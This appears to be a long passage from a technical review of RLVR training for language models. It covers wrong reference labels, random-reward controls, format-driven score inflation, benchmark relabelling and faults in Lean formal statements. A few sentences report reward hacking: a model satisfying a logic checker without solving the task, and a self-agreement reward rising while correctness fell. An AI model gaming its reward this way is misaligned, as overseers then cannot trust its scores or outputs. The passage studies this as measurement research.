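Zhu and Kang explain the loss as a "confirmation bias loop". The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, and its entropy was 9% lower on average. They conclude that training rewarded mistakes the model already favoured, which made it explore less. The higher reward is expected, since the labels are the model's own most common answers. The lower entropy is better evidence for their explanation, although a model can become more confident without getting worse.

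Averaged over the tests, the model trained on wrong labels was more accurate than the untrained model only when each had a single attempt. With several attempts (pass@k with k above 1), it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, while the model trained on correct labels scored 4.6 to 16.6 points higher than every other model.

If training makes a model's answers more uniform, the model can become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem within several attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 30% of attempts before training, and afterwards solves one in 70% of attempts and the other never. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 30% to 35%, but its pass@8 falls from 94% to 50%.

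Responses also became shorter, by 5.2% to 23.9% depending on the share of wrong labels. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with correct labels to 932 with only wrong labels. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning. That is plausible for AIME, where solutions need many steps, but shorter responses alone are not enough to show that reasoning got worse.

### How the loss grows with the share of wrong labels

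Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct labels in different proportions. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. They conclude that no share of wrong labels is safe.

Other experiments found that models tolerated more wrong reference answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. In most settings, test scores with up to 30% wrong answers were close to those with correct answers. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers, but the Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. In mathematics, the Llama models' training reward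 hardly changed as the share of wrong answers rose, so the models learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Zhu and Kang call a loss of 1.5 points "measurable", but on the charts of Rahman and colleagues it would look "close" to the clean result. The studies also used different problems. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels come from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, so the right answer started out less likely than the wrong label. Yang and colleagues assumed the right answer starts out more likely when they derived their threshold.

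Rahman and colleagues also provide evidence that wrong labels do harm beyond displacing useful ones. Trained on only eight problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 when its training reward levelled off, and a run with 2,048 problems was no better at the same step. If so few correct references are enough, a model that loses accuracy despite having thousands of them is probably learning something harmful from the wrong ones.

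In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy dropped suddenly as the share of wrong labels rose. With active wrong labels, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.8% on MATH-500 when 10% of labels were wrong, 74.2% at 70%, and 43.0% at 90%, below its starting score of 52.6%. Zhu and Kang saw a more gradual decline, possibly because their labels were fixed, while Yang and colleagues kept renewing the wrong labels during training.

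### Why random reference answers are worse than random rewards

Zhu and Kang also gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its reference. They stopped training after two passes because accuracy had collapsed in trial runs, and the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. Random rewards had raised the same model's score. Zhu and Kang do not propose a mechanism for the collapse, but the arithmetic of GRPO suggests one.

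A random reference rarely matches any response. If a group of 16 responses contains five different whole numbers in the range, the chance of a match is 0.5%. With 64 problems per step, about one group every three steps would change the model. That is fewer than in the experiment that gave each response a random reward with probability 0.001, where the score rose.

The difference is in who gets the reward. A coin toss gives every response an average advantage of zero. A random reference rewards all responses that share an answer, and each distinct answer has the same chance of matching, however many responses give it. Suppose the question is how many of the 36 marbles are not red. Five of eight responses give the correct 24, and the other three give 12, 26 and 48. Each of the four numbers is equally likely to be the random reference:

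| Random reference | Each response with 24 (correct) | Response that matches a wrong reference | Each other wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | +0.775 | – | −1.291 |
| 12, 26 or 48 | −0.378 | +2.646 | −0.378 |

Averaged over the four cases, a correct response gets −0.09 and a wrong one gets +0.15. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation gives the largest push to a reward that only one response earns. Training therefore moves the model away from its common answers and towards its rare ones, which hurts a model whose common answers are mostly right. Training also favours whole numbers on problems whose answers are fractions or expressions.

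This accounts for the direction of the change but not necessarily for its size, since other settings also differed between the two studies. Zhu and Kang's settings use one update per step, so clipping has no effect, and a learning rate ten times that of Shao and colleagues. Larger updates can do more damage when their direction is poor. Zhu and Kang did not train with random rewards, so these might also have failed in their setup.

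### Improved algorithms with half the labels wrong

Several variants of GRPO promise more stable training, and some target reward errors directly. Zhu and Kang tested five of them on data with 50% wrong labels:

- Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation and removes a bias related to response length.
- PGFC is the correction by Cai and colleagues for known error rates. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate.
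- *DAPO* discards uniform groups and loosens the upper clipping limit.
- TIS adds to *DAPO* a correction for differences between the model that writes the responses and the model in training.
- SAPO replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one.

No variant beat plain GRPO on the same data by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels. None improved pass@k.

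Discarding uniform groups cannot help much here, because groups in which no response matches the wrong label were already harmless. PGFC is not designed for errors that depend on the problem. The test is less informative about the variants that change the clipping, because they might behave differently with several updates per step.

### Errors that people made

The wrong labels in these experiments came from a model, and human mistakes may have different effects. Zhu and Kang therefore studied Text2SQL, the task of translating a question into a SQL database query. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. If the question asks how many customers placed an order but the reference query counts orders, a correct query can return a different number and get no reward.

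One study took 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL dataset. For each faulty item, one author proposed a correction and another checked it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. They corrected 372 items (62%), then trained five open models on the original and the corrected items. The models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which date from 2024 and 2025 and have 32 to 685 billion parameters.

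Every model did worse when it trained on the original items, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test set was a BIRD benchmark of 498 questions, of which the company Arcwise had corrected 161. On an uncorrected benchmark, a model could score points by reproducing the kinds of mistakes in the training data. PGFC again did not help consistently, and with GPT-OSS-120B it did clearly worse than plain GRPO.

This is the paper's strongest evidence for developers, because the errors are real, the models are large, and all five results go in the same direction. It does not show how the errors cause the loss. The original set has only 228 correct items and the corrected one has about 600, so the gap includes the benefit of more usable references as well as any harm from wrong ones. Training on the 228 correct items alone would separate the two effects. The set is also small, and each model saw every item ten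 times, so the same wrong reference could affect training repeatedly.

### What the two papers disagree on

Zhu and Kang call the 2025 findings invalid, but their own results contradict only part of them. Shao and colleagues had already found that training on incorrect labels raised MATH-500 scores by 5.0 points less than training on correct ones, and Zhu and Kang still find that models trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model at one attempt, averaged over the tests. Neither paper claims that wrong labels teach new mathematics, and Shao and colleagues attribute their gains to abilities from pretraining. Gupta and Joshi reconcile Zhu and Kang's results with studies of random flips by noting that the kinds of error differ. That does not settle this dispute, because Zhu and Kang, like Shao and colleagues, used the model's own wrong answers.

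Training on wrong labels gave MATH-500 accuracy 5.0 points lower than training on correct ones in Shao and colleagues' 2025 study, and 9.0 points lower in Zhu and Kang's 2026 study. Removing the correct labels, which raised the share of wrong ones from 83.6% to 100%, probably explains some of the difference. It would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points if accuracy falls evenly between Zhu and Kang's figures for 10% and 100% wrong labels. Training length may explain more. Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the one trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Shao and colleagues stopped at step 300, when the gap would have been smaller.

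The correct labels arguably mattered more than this. The 2025 set contained about 2,500 of them, and far fewer were enough for large gains in one-shot training and in Yang and colleagues' run with 90% inactive labels. But when that 90% was active, as most of the 2025 labels were, the correct 10% did not prevent the fall to 43.0%.

The papers also differ on why wrong labels help. Shao and colleagues proposed that the labels are close to the correct answers or that they implicitly reward format. In their runs, incorrect labels beat the format reward by 2.2 points after 150 steps and by 10.3 after 300. That lead disappeared when Zhu and Kang used cleaned labels, which favours the format explanation and suggests that correct labels in the uncleaned set had produced the rest of the gain. The evidence would be stronger if Zhu and Kang had also trained on the uncleaned labels in their own setup,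 since the change in settings could also have removed the lead.

The cleaning cannot easily explain another difference. Training on wrong answers produced a large gain on MATH-500 in 2025, but Zhu and Kang's model trained with wrong labels scored only about the same as the untrained model on that test. The prompt is a likely cause, because it can change the untrained model's score by almost 20 points. A model that starts with a high score has much less to gain from a reward that mainly teaches it to present its answers properly.

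## How to tell whether the checker caused a gain

A prompt can raise an untrained model's score by almost 20 points without any checker. When a score rises after RLVR, the checker is therefore only one of several possible causes:

- The checker rewarded correct responses more often than wrong ones, and the model learned from the difference.
- The model learned to write its answer in the form that the test's scoring program expects.
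- Training made up for a prompt that suited the untrained model badly.
- The model switched to a method it already had, such as Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python.
- The model recalled test problems from its pretraining data.

Only the first cause needs a correct answer key. To measure its effect, we need the score the same model would have reached with the same problems, prompt and number of steps, but with rewards that contain no information about correctness, such as coin tosses. Mao and colleagues prove that if the rewards are independent of the responses, swapping the checker for any other, even one that accepts only wrong answers, leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged. The proof assumes that nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

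### Subtracting a control run

Shao and colleagues found that ground-truth rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. We can attribute the 7.7-point difference, about a quarter of the gain, to the correctness signal. If we compare with the format reward instead, which raised the score by 13.8 points, we can attribute 15.3 points to the correctness signal, about half the gain.

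The format reward should leave less for the checker than the random reward does, because it already teaches the model to give a readable answer. After 150 steps it did:

| Control | Score after 150 steps | Lead of ground truth | Score after 300 steps | Lead of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | 65.0 | 13.2 | 70.8 | 7.7 |
| Format reward | 71.4 | 6.8 | 63.2 | 15.3 |

The order reversed because the random run was still improving at step 150, while the format run went on to lose 8.2 points. More than half of the 15.3 points is therefore damage from the format reward and does not measure the value of correct answers.

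The size of the test adds uncertainty. If we treat the 500 problems as a random sample, the 7.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty.

We also can't split the 29.1 points into shares for each cause. Four changes that involve no correct answers raised this model's score: the format reward (13.8 points), the random reward (21.4), a forced opening sentence about Python (15.0) and a meaningless prompt (19.4). These gains add up to 69.6 points, but the untrained model missed only 50.6% of the problems, so different changes must have fixed many of the same problems. The sum can also be too small, because if the model solves a problem only when it both uses Python and boxes its answer, neither change helps on its own.

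### Where the extra correct answers came from

Shao and colleagues' split of the test problems by method, given earlier for the format reward, yields these counts for ground truth and random rewards at step 150:

| Method before → after | Problems, ground truth | Extra correct answers | Problems, random reward | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | +14 | 268 | −9 |
| Words → code | 72 | +36 | 142 | +64 |
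| Words → words | 103 | +62 | 33 | +16 |
| Code → words | 160 | +32 | 57 | +7 |
| All | 500 | +144 | 500 | +78 |

The model trained on ground truth solved 66 more problems than the one trained on random rewards. Its whole lead came from problems that the trained model answered in words, where ground truth added 94 correct answers and random rewards added 23. On problems answered with code, random rewards added slightly more (55 against 50).

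The model answered 263 problems in words after ground-truth training, with 82% correct, but only 90 after training with random rewards, with 80% correct. The checker's signal seems to have let the model answer many more problems in words without losing accuracy. But the models may have used words mainly on problems that suit that approach, so the table can't show how either would do if it had to answer every problem in words.

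### A fair score for the untrained model

A gain also depends on the score it starts from. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, the one-shot paper and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. Without rerunning the models, they compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Qwen's official figures or a standardised evaluation, and found that most of the papers reported scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

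They blame prompt formats, answer parsing, sampling temperature and limits on response length. Some of the official figures come from prompts that include worked examples, which the papers did not use. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the measured gain depends considerably on the choice of starting score. The Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues) reported in a later post that meaningless Latin filler text gave a higher starting score than all three ordinary prompts they compared it with.

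| How the untrained model got its score | Untrained score | Gain from ground truth | Gain from random reward | Gain from format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's standard instruction | 49.4 | +29.1 | +21.4 | +13.8 |
| Standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues cite | 64.3 | +14.2 | +6.5 | −1.1 |
| Forced opening sentence about Python | 64.4 | +14.1 | +6.4 | −1.2 |
| Latin filler text | 68.8 | +9.7 | +2.0 | −5.6 |

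The table keeps the trained models' scores fixed, but a better prompt might raise those too. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because the trained models had not been released when they wrote. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) checked it on a different model in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 100 steps on GSM8K. With the default prompt, the model's score rose from 11.1% before training to 75.4% after. With a reworded prompt, the untrained and trained models scored 54.4% and 74.5%. The reworded prompt raised the untrained model's score by 43.3 points and lowered the trained model's by 0.9, so the gain from training shrank from 64.3 points to 20.1.

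A developer who tries many prompts for the untrained model on the test problems and keeps the best one gives that model an unfair advantage. It is better to choose the prompt on other problems and give the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and the same length limit. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends averaging the scores of 32 separate single attempts per problem, with the same checker and the same family of prompts for every model.

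### Correct answers that the scoring program misses

Chang and colleagues also measured how much of the gain was only a change of format. Their prompt asked for the answer after four hash marks. A strict program accepted only an answer in that place, while a lenient one fell back on the last number in the response if it found none there. The rise in the lenient score estimates the improvement in the answers, and the rest of the strict gain comes from format:

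| Model (all Instruct versions) | Strict score before | Strict score after | Gain from format | Gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | +59.7 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | +26.2 | +5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | +15.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | +14.1 | −0.2 |

The last number in a response isn't always the answer the model settled on, so people judged the responses in three settings. In those settings too, the strict score rose by more than the share of correct answers.

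The models learned something closer to a habit than to the useful skill of putting an answer where other software needs it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used hash marks in 95% of responses when asked to. After Chang and colleagues trained it to use a box instead, that share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth.

Answer format can also inflate gains on subjects outside the training. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested released models that other researchers had trained with RLVR on mathematics, along with their untrained versions, on three multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge). On one question about average speed, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained version put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that searches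 only for a box credits only the second answer.

Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with a single extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain for that pair of models was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's. Over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and all three tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain came from format. The share was 77% when language models judged a sample of whole responses.

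These percentages depend heavily on the setup. With a third extractor, from Qwen's own code, the gain on the ARC-Challenge outputs was only 1.0 point, because that extractor recognised correct answers that Lyu's had missed. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the *DAPO* method, the format gain was only 2.1% of the total, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. In free-form mathematics, where both versions box nearly all their answers, the format gain was close to zero for the box-only extractors. Lyu did not reproduce the evaluations behind any published score. Still, of 17 published multiple-choice results in a survey of recent releases, at least 13 relied on answers extracted from generated text, so the same error could affect them.

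### What each control rules out

No single control deals with all five causes:

| Control | What it can rule out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | That this kind of training raises the score whatever the reward | A learned answer format |
| Format rewards | That a readable answer is enough | Differences in how long each run keeps improving |
| A tuned prompt for the untrained model | A badly chosen starting point | A method that none of the prompts brought out |
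| Problems written after pretraining | Recall of the test | Format, or a switch of method |
| Several model families | A habit of one family | Anything that the families share |
| Several training runs | Luck | Anything that happens in every run |
| Pass@k | A model that only repeats its usual answers more consistently | Recall, or a switch of method |
| A trusted second checker | Errors in the first checker, including missed formats | Errors in a shared answer key |

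Gupta and Joshi recommend most of these in their reporting protocol. They also ask for the scores of both the final and the best versions of the model, because the best score may be due to chance.

### A random-reward run in a developer's report

Developers' technical reports seem to seldom include a random-reward run, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the OLMo 3 models, does. The developers removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests, then trained the base model directly with RLVR on about 13,300 mathematics problems. With correct rewards, its AIME 2024 and 2025 scores rose steeply over the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. When they repeated the training with a random reward of 1 or 0 for each response, the score on every benchmark stayed flat or got worse.

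The developers take this as evidence that the model had not seen the tests, but a model could have seen them and still not improved. Random rewards don't bring out every memorized answer, and they can't raise a model's score by bringing out answers it already gives before training. Mao and colleagues also found that random rewards can raise scores on new problems, so a rise would not have proved contamination either.

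The random-reward run is more useful as evidence about the checker. It did not raise the scores, so the AIME gains must have depended on correct rewards. Correct rewards could still have raised the scores by teaching the model an answer format, which random rewards can't do. The developers reduced this risk by choosing a simple prompt for each subject based on how well the untrained model did with it, and by removing the request for a boxed answer from the test prompts.

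The result of a random-reward run may not carry over to other models or benchmarks. Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems in versions of OLMo-3-7B from late in mid-training. In SmolLM2-1.7B, correct rewards worked well, but random rewards did little at any stage they tested. If a random-reward run shows no gain on one benchmark, that is therefore evidence only about that model and that benchmark.

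### New problems, other models and repeated runs

Problems written after a model's pretraining rule out recall, but a gain on them may still come from abilities the model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the surprising results of RLVR depend on how well a model already fits a task, as measured by pass@k before training. Both of the models tested in the paper were a good fit for two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks with invented rules, and showed no sign of contamination on them. The paper found that effects such as gains from spurious rewards do not require contamination.

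Correct rewards don't help every model either. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random arithmetic with correct rewards, and it did not beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With spurious rewards, it fell below its starting score. A model's starting score does not reliably predict what training will do. Mao and colleagues describe two versions of an OLMo model that both started at 3.5%. With the same correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

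Testing several model families would expose such differences, but Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, though some also trained other models. This matters because Qwen2.5-Math's training data probably included MATH-500 and AIME 2024, two of the most widely used tests. Shao and colleagues warn that if a new reward works only on Qwen, the gain may not come from the reward.

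Repeated runs matter most for the random-reward control. Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct three times with correct rewards, and the final scores were between 85.1% and 86.1%. Random rewards can produce much larger differences between runs, as they did for Mao and colleagues. If final scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, the difference between one run with correct rewards and one with random rewards has a standard error of 7.1 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points in the subtraction. With eight runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

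### Several attempts and a second checker

Pass@k helps separate new ability from greater consistency. Yue and colleagues found in 2025, according to Lyu, that models trained with RLVR beat their base models when k was small but lost to them when k was large. *Olmo 3* reports a decent rise in pass@32 and interprets this as a sign that training took the model beyond its initial abilities.

Format also matters less with many attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves a problem in half its attempts but puts the answer in the box only a fifth of the time. A checker that accepts only boxed answers then gives a pass@1 of 10% instead of 50%, but the chance of at least one credited answer in 32 attempts is still 97%. Pass@32 is useless for multiple-choice questions with four options, because random guessing succeeds at least once in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time.

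An average can also hide losses on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained on rewards from their own answers. Together, the models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and started solving another 0.7%, but their single-attempt accuracy did not fall. A problem-by-problem comparison would have shown the losses.

A second checker is most useful if developers run it throughout training without using it for the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model learned to satisfy a logic checker without working out the rule the task asked for. Its training reward and its score on a stricter check began to diverge around step 250. In another experiment, the model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

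Adding a second checker after training takes little compute. Lyu's rescoring needed only the stored responses and ran on a laptop, which is one reason to publish the responses, as Chandak and colleagues ask. But a second checker that uses the same answer key will repeat every error in that key, so someone still has to check the key.

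## Where people decide what counts as correct

Checking an answer key means reviewing decisions people made when they built the dataset. For the marble problem, someone chose the subject, worded the question, stored 1/3 as the answer and decided whether 0.33 also counts. The checker then applies those choices to every response in training.

### Decisions made before training

Choosing only problems with verifiable answers leaves out a good deal of physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from research physicists, looking for answers that are simple to verify and hard to guess. Quantum field theory has many such problems, and other fields have few. Deciding which question is worth asking comes long before any calculation and has no verifiable answer.

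People also decide what counts as correct when they word the question. One physicist asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material, for both fast and slow axions. The answer is a formula that can take many equivalent forms, so Chandra and colleagues added specific values and asked for two numbers. A program can compare numbers easily, but these two cover only slow axions.

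A question's wording can also allow two answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark question about the lowest energy of a small magnetic system. The question left unclear whether the operators in the energy formula were Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two operators, so the two readings give answers that differ by a factor of four. An expert fixed the question by writing out the formula.

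MedCalc-Bench is a set of patient notes, each with a question that asks for a medical score or measurement. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. For an 87-year-old man whose kidney function is listed as 25.238 in the answer key, answers from 23.98 to 26.50 pass. The same rule requires an exact match for a coma score, which is a whole number no higher than 15, because 5% of 15 is less than one point.

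In programming, whoever writes the tests decides which behaviours matter, down to the wording of a warning in the pandas task described earlier. In every field, when a response and the answer key disagree, a person or model has to decide what counts as correct, but they are often brought in only when a dataset is being repaired.

### Physicians and a model relabel a medical dataset

For MedCalc-Bench, GPT-3.5 matched notes with questions, GPT-4 pulled the relevant values out of each note, and scripts calculated the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test labels in three steps.

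In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each label five times, with the record of how the scripts had reached it. It flagged 279 labels (26.6%) in at least four of the five reviews. One label rested on an albumin value that was probably the patient's haemoglobin. Another came from a script that counted part of the coma score twice. A third applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

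In the second step, five copies of the same model recomputed every score from the note and the question alone. They agreed well enough to give a new label for 887 cases. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the copies concluded that the note did not allow an answer. That makes 286 changed labels, or 27.3% of the test set. The two steps gave nearly the same percentage, but one model carried out both, so its consistent mistakes would appear in both.

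In the third step, three physicians reviewed 50 of the 286 disputed cases, one physician per case, and usually worked out the score without seeing either label. The recomputed label agreed with the physician in 37 cases and the original label in 10, so in at least three cases the physician agreed with neither. The original labels' 20% agreement rate does not measure their overall accuracy, because Ye and colleagues picked cases where the two labels were far apart. They also counted whole-number scores below 20 as agreeing if they differed by one point, which is wrong under the benchmark's scoring.

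When a physician's answer revealed a consistent bias in the model, the researchers also changed the model's labels for other patients with the same question. They could not settle some disagreements this way, because many notes cover weeks of a patient's care and the question doesn't specify which day to score. Guidelines also change. A daily methadone dose of 70 mg counts as 840 mg of morphine under the 2016 US rule, which multiplies by 12, and 329 mg under the current one, which multiplies by 4.7. Some US states still seem to use the older rule. A physician can choose one, but doing so sets a policy rather than correcting an error.

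Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B (2025) with GRPO on 4,593 training cases, one with the original labels and one with the model's recomputed labels. They used the physicians' answers only for evaluation. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 physician-labelled cases. Late in training, the copy with recomputed labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points, or about seven cases.

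That is good evidence that labels matter, but the size of the effect is specific to those 50 cases, which the researchers chose because the labels disagreed. On all 887 relabelled cases the gap was 8.7 points, and the recomputed labels were also used for scoring. Part of the gap probably comes from declining to answer when a note lacks the information. The original labels always contain an answer, so the first copy could never earn a reward for declining. That was the correct response in 66 of the 887 cases, which account for 7.4 points of the total score. The experiment also had only one run per set of labels, so the narrow intervals that Ye and colleagues report (about 1.5 points either way) describe variation between saved versions of the same run.

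### A sentence that changed the right answer

Zhang and colleagues repaired SWE-Gym tasks by changing the task text and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. When a hidden test checked for something the issue never mentioned, they usually tried to add the missing requirement to the task. They kept the new text only if two models agreed that it did not give away the solution and the task then passed the audit again. Of 588 repair attempts, 184 succeeded. After the repairs, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each repaired task. Its success rate did not rise on unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again.

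In the Moto task described earlier, the added sentence changed which patches were correct. A patch that raised the right error with its own message was a valid fix until the task specified the message. The researchers could have kept the issue's meaning by relaxing the test to accept any message, but they took that approach for only one task. Although either repair removes the mismatch, adding the sentence rewards following an exact instruction, while relaxing the test rewards any patch that fixes the fault.

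Models also settled most of the disputes. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two auditing models disagreed or were unsure, the models reviewed each other's evidence and debated, which cleared 171. People checked samples, including one of 15 passing patches for which the audit had a counterexample. Two of the researchers reviewed these patches, and one called 10 incorrect and the other 12, so running code did not settle these cases either.

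### Formal proof

Formal proof leaves the checker the least room for error. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's claim that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Software around the kernel has occasionally failed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success without a finished proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have fixed. The more lasting limit is that the kernel certifies the formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether it means what its author intended.

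Errors in translating a problem into Lean are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula that looks right may mean something else. In one combinatorics problem, the translation contained conditions that nothing could satisfy, which made the theorem trivially true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of the fault. Several versions contain the same problems, so these counts are not error rates. The faults can raise or lower scores, because a statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the original problem and a false one is impossible to prove. Two provers solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two.

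Three 2026 studies compared formal statements more directly with the mathematics behind them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, by Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, covers the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal. *Paper2Lean* describes a system of AI agents that translates whole papers and proves the results. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks.

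| Study | Who wrote the formal statements | Who audited them | Unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | Mathematicians, by hand over ten months | AI models, after a manual review | 11 of 50 |
| *Paper2Lean* | AI agents | Four experts, two for each paper | 21, in 7 of 20 papers |
| *Beyond Compilation* | AI agent | Three reviewers, on outputs that two model judges had rejected | 54 of the 198 that compiled |

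Every Lean file in the *Paper2Lean* audit was complete and valid. The *Beyond Compilation* figure is a minimum, because the three reviewers did not go through the outputs that the model judges had accepted. (A separate check of 70 accepted outputs found three more errors.)

The first row is the most instructive, because specialists had written and reviewed those statements before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 of them. The models also found seven papers whose published theorems were false as written, nearly always because a trivial condition was missing. One theorem bounds a probability by an expression containing the logarithm of a size ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then zero, but the paper doesn't state that ℓ must be at least 2. Where the intended meaning was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors. Lean can't determine,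 for example, whether an author used "solution" of an equation to mean a smooth function or one of several weaker notions.

By October 2026, entrants to a public leaderboard had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are therefore true as formalised, but they could still differ from the paper's statements.

People must judge more when the statement contains more. When Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Claude agents wrote and checked all the intermediate statements. An error in one of those could waste time but could not make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks the whole chain. So a reader needs to check only the one line and the definitions it uses. By contrast, Browning and colleagues judged that for 30 of the 207 papers they considered, writing the definitions behind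 the main theorem would itself be a major research project.

A reader also has to check which theorem the code proves. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, and the code proves a corollary of it.

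### When the model is better than the author of the key

In *TheoPhysEval*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they asked the physicists who had contributed those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, the model's answer to each of those problems was right. Two other questions left a convention unstated, so the researchers widened the key to accept the conventions the models had used.

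The stronger the model, the larger the share of its failures that come from faulty keys, as with the problems that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve. Suppose that 5% of references are wrong and that the model never happens to match a wrong one:

| Share of soundly labelled problems that the model solves | Marked failures that are the key's fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |

Ansari and colleagues found this pattern across six physics benchmarks. Physicists traced 308 errors to their source. Of these, 194 came from the question or the reference answer, 95 from the grading program, and only 19 from the model. For four of the benchmarks, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong reference answer that the model had matched.

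In training, a wrong reference answer does little harm if a strong model never matches it, as with the inactive labels described earlier. It becomes harmful when the model occasionally makes the same mistake as the expert.

In *TheoPhysEval*, the contributors themselves decided what was correct when the model's answer differed from the reference. This is reasonable, since a physicist can redo a calculation once it is in doubt, but it corrects only the reference answers that differ from the model's. Some contributors had also used AI tools for their original solutions, so the answer key was not wholly independent of models to begin with.

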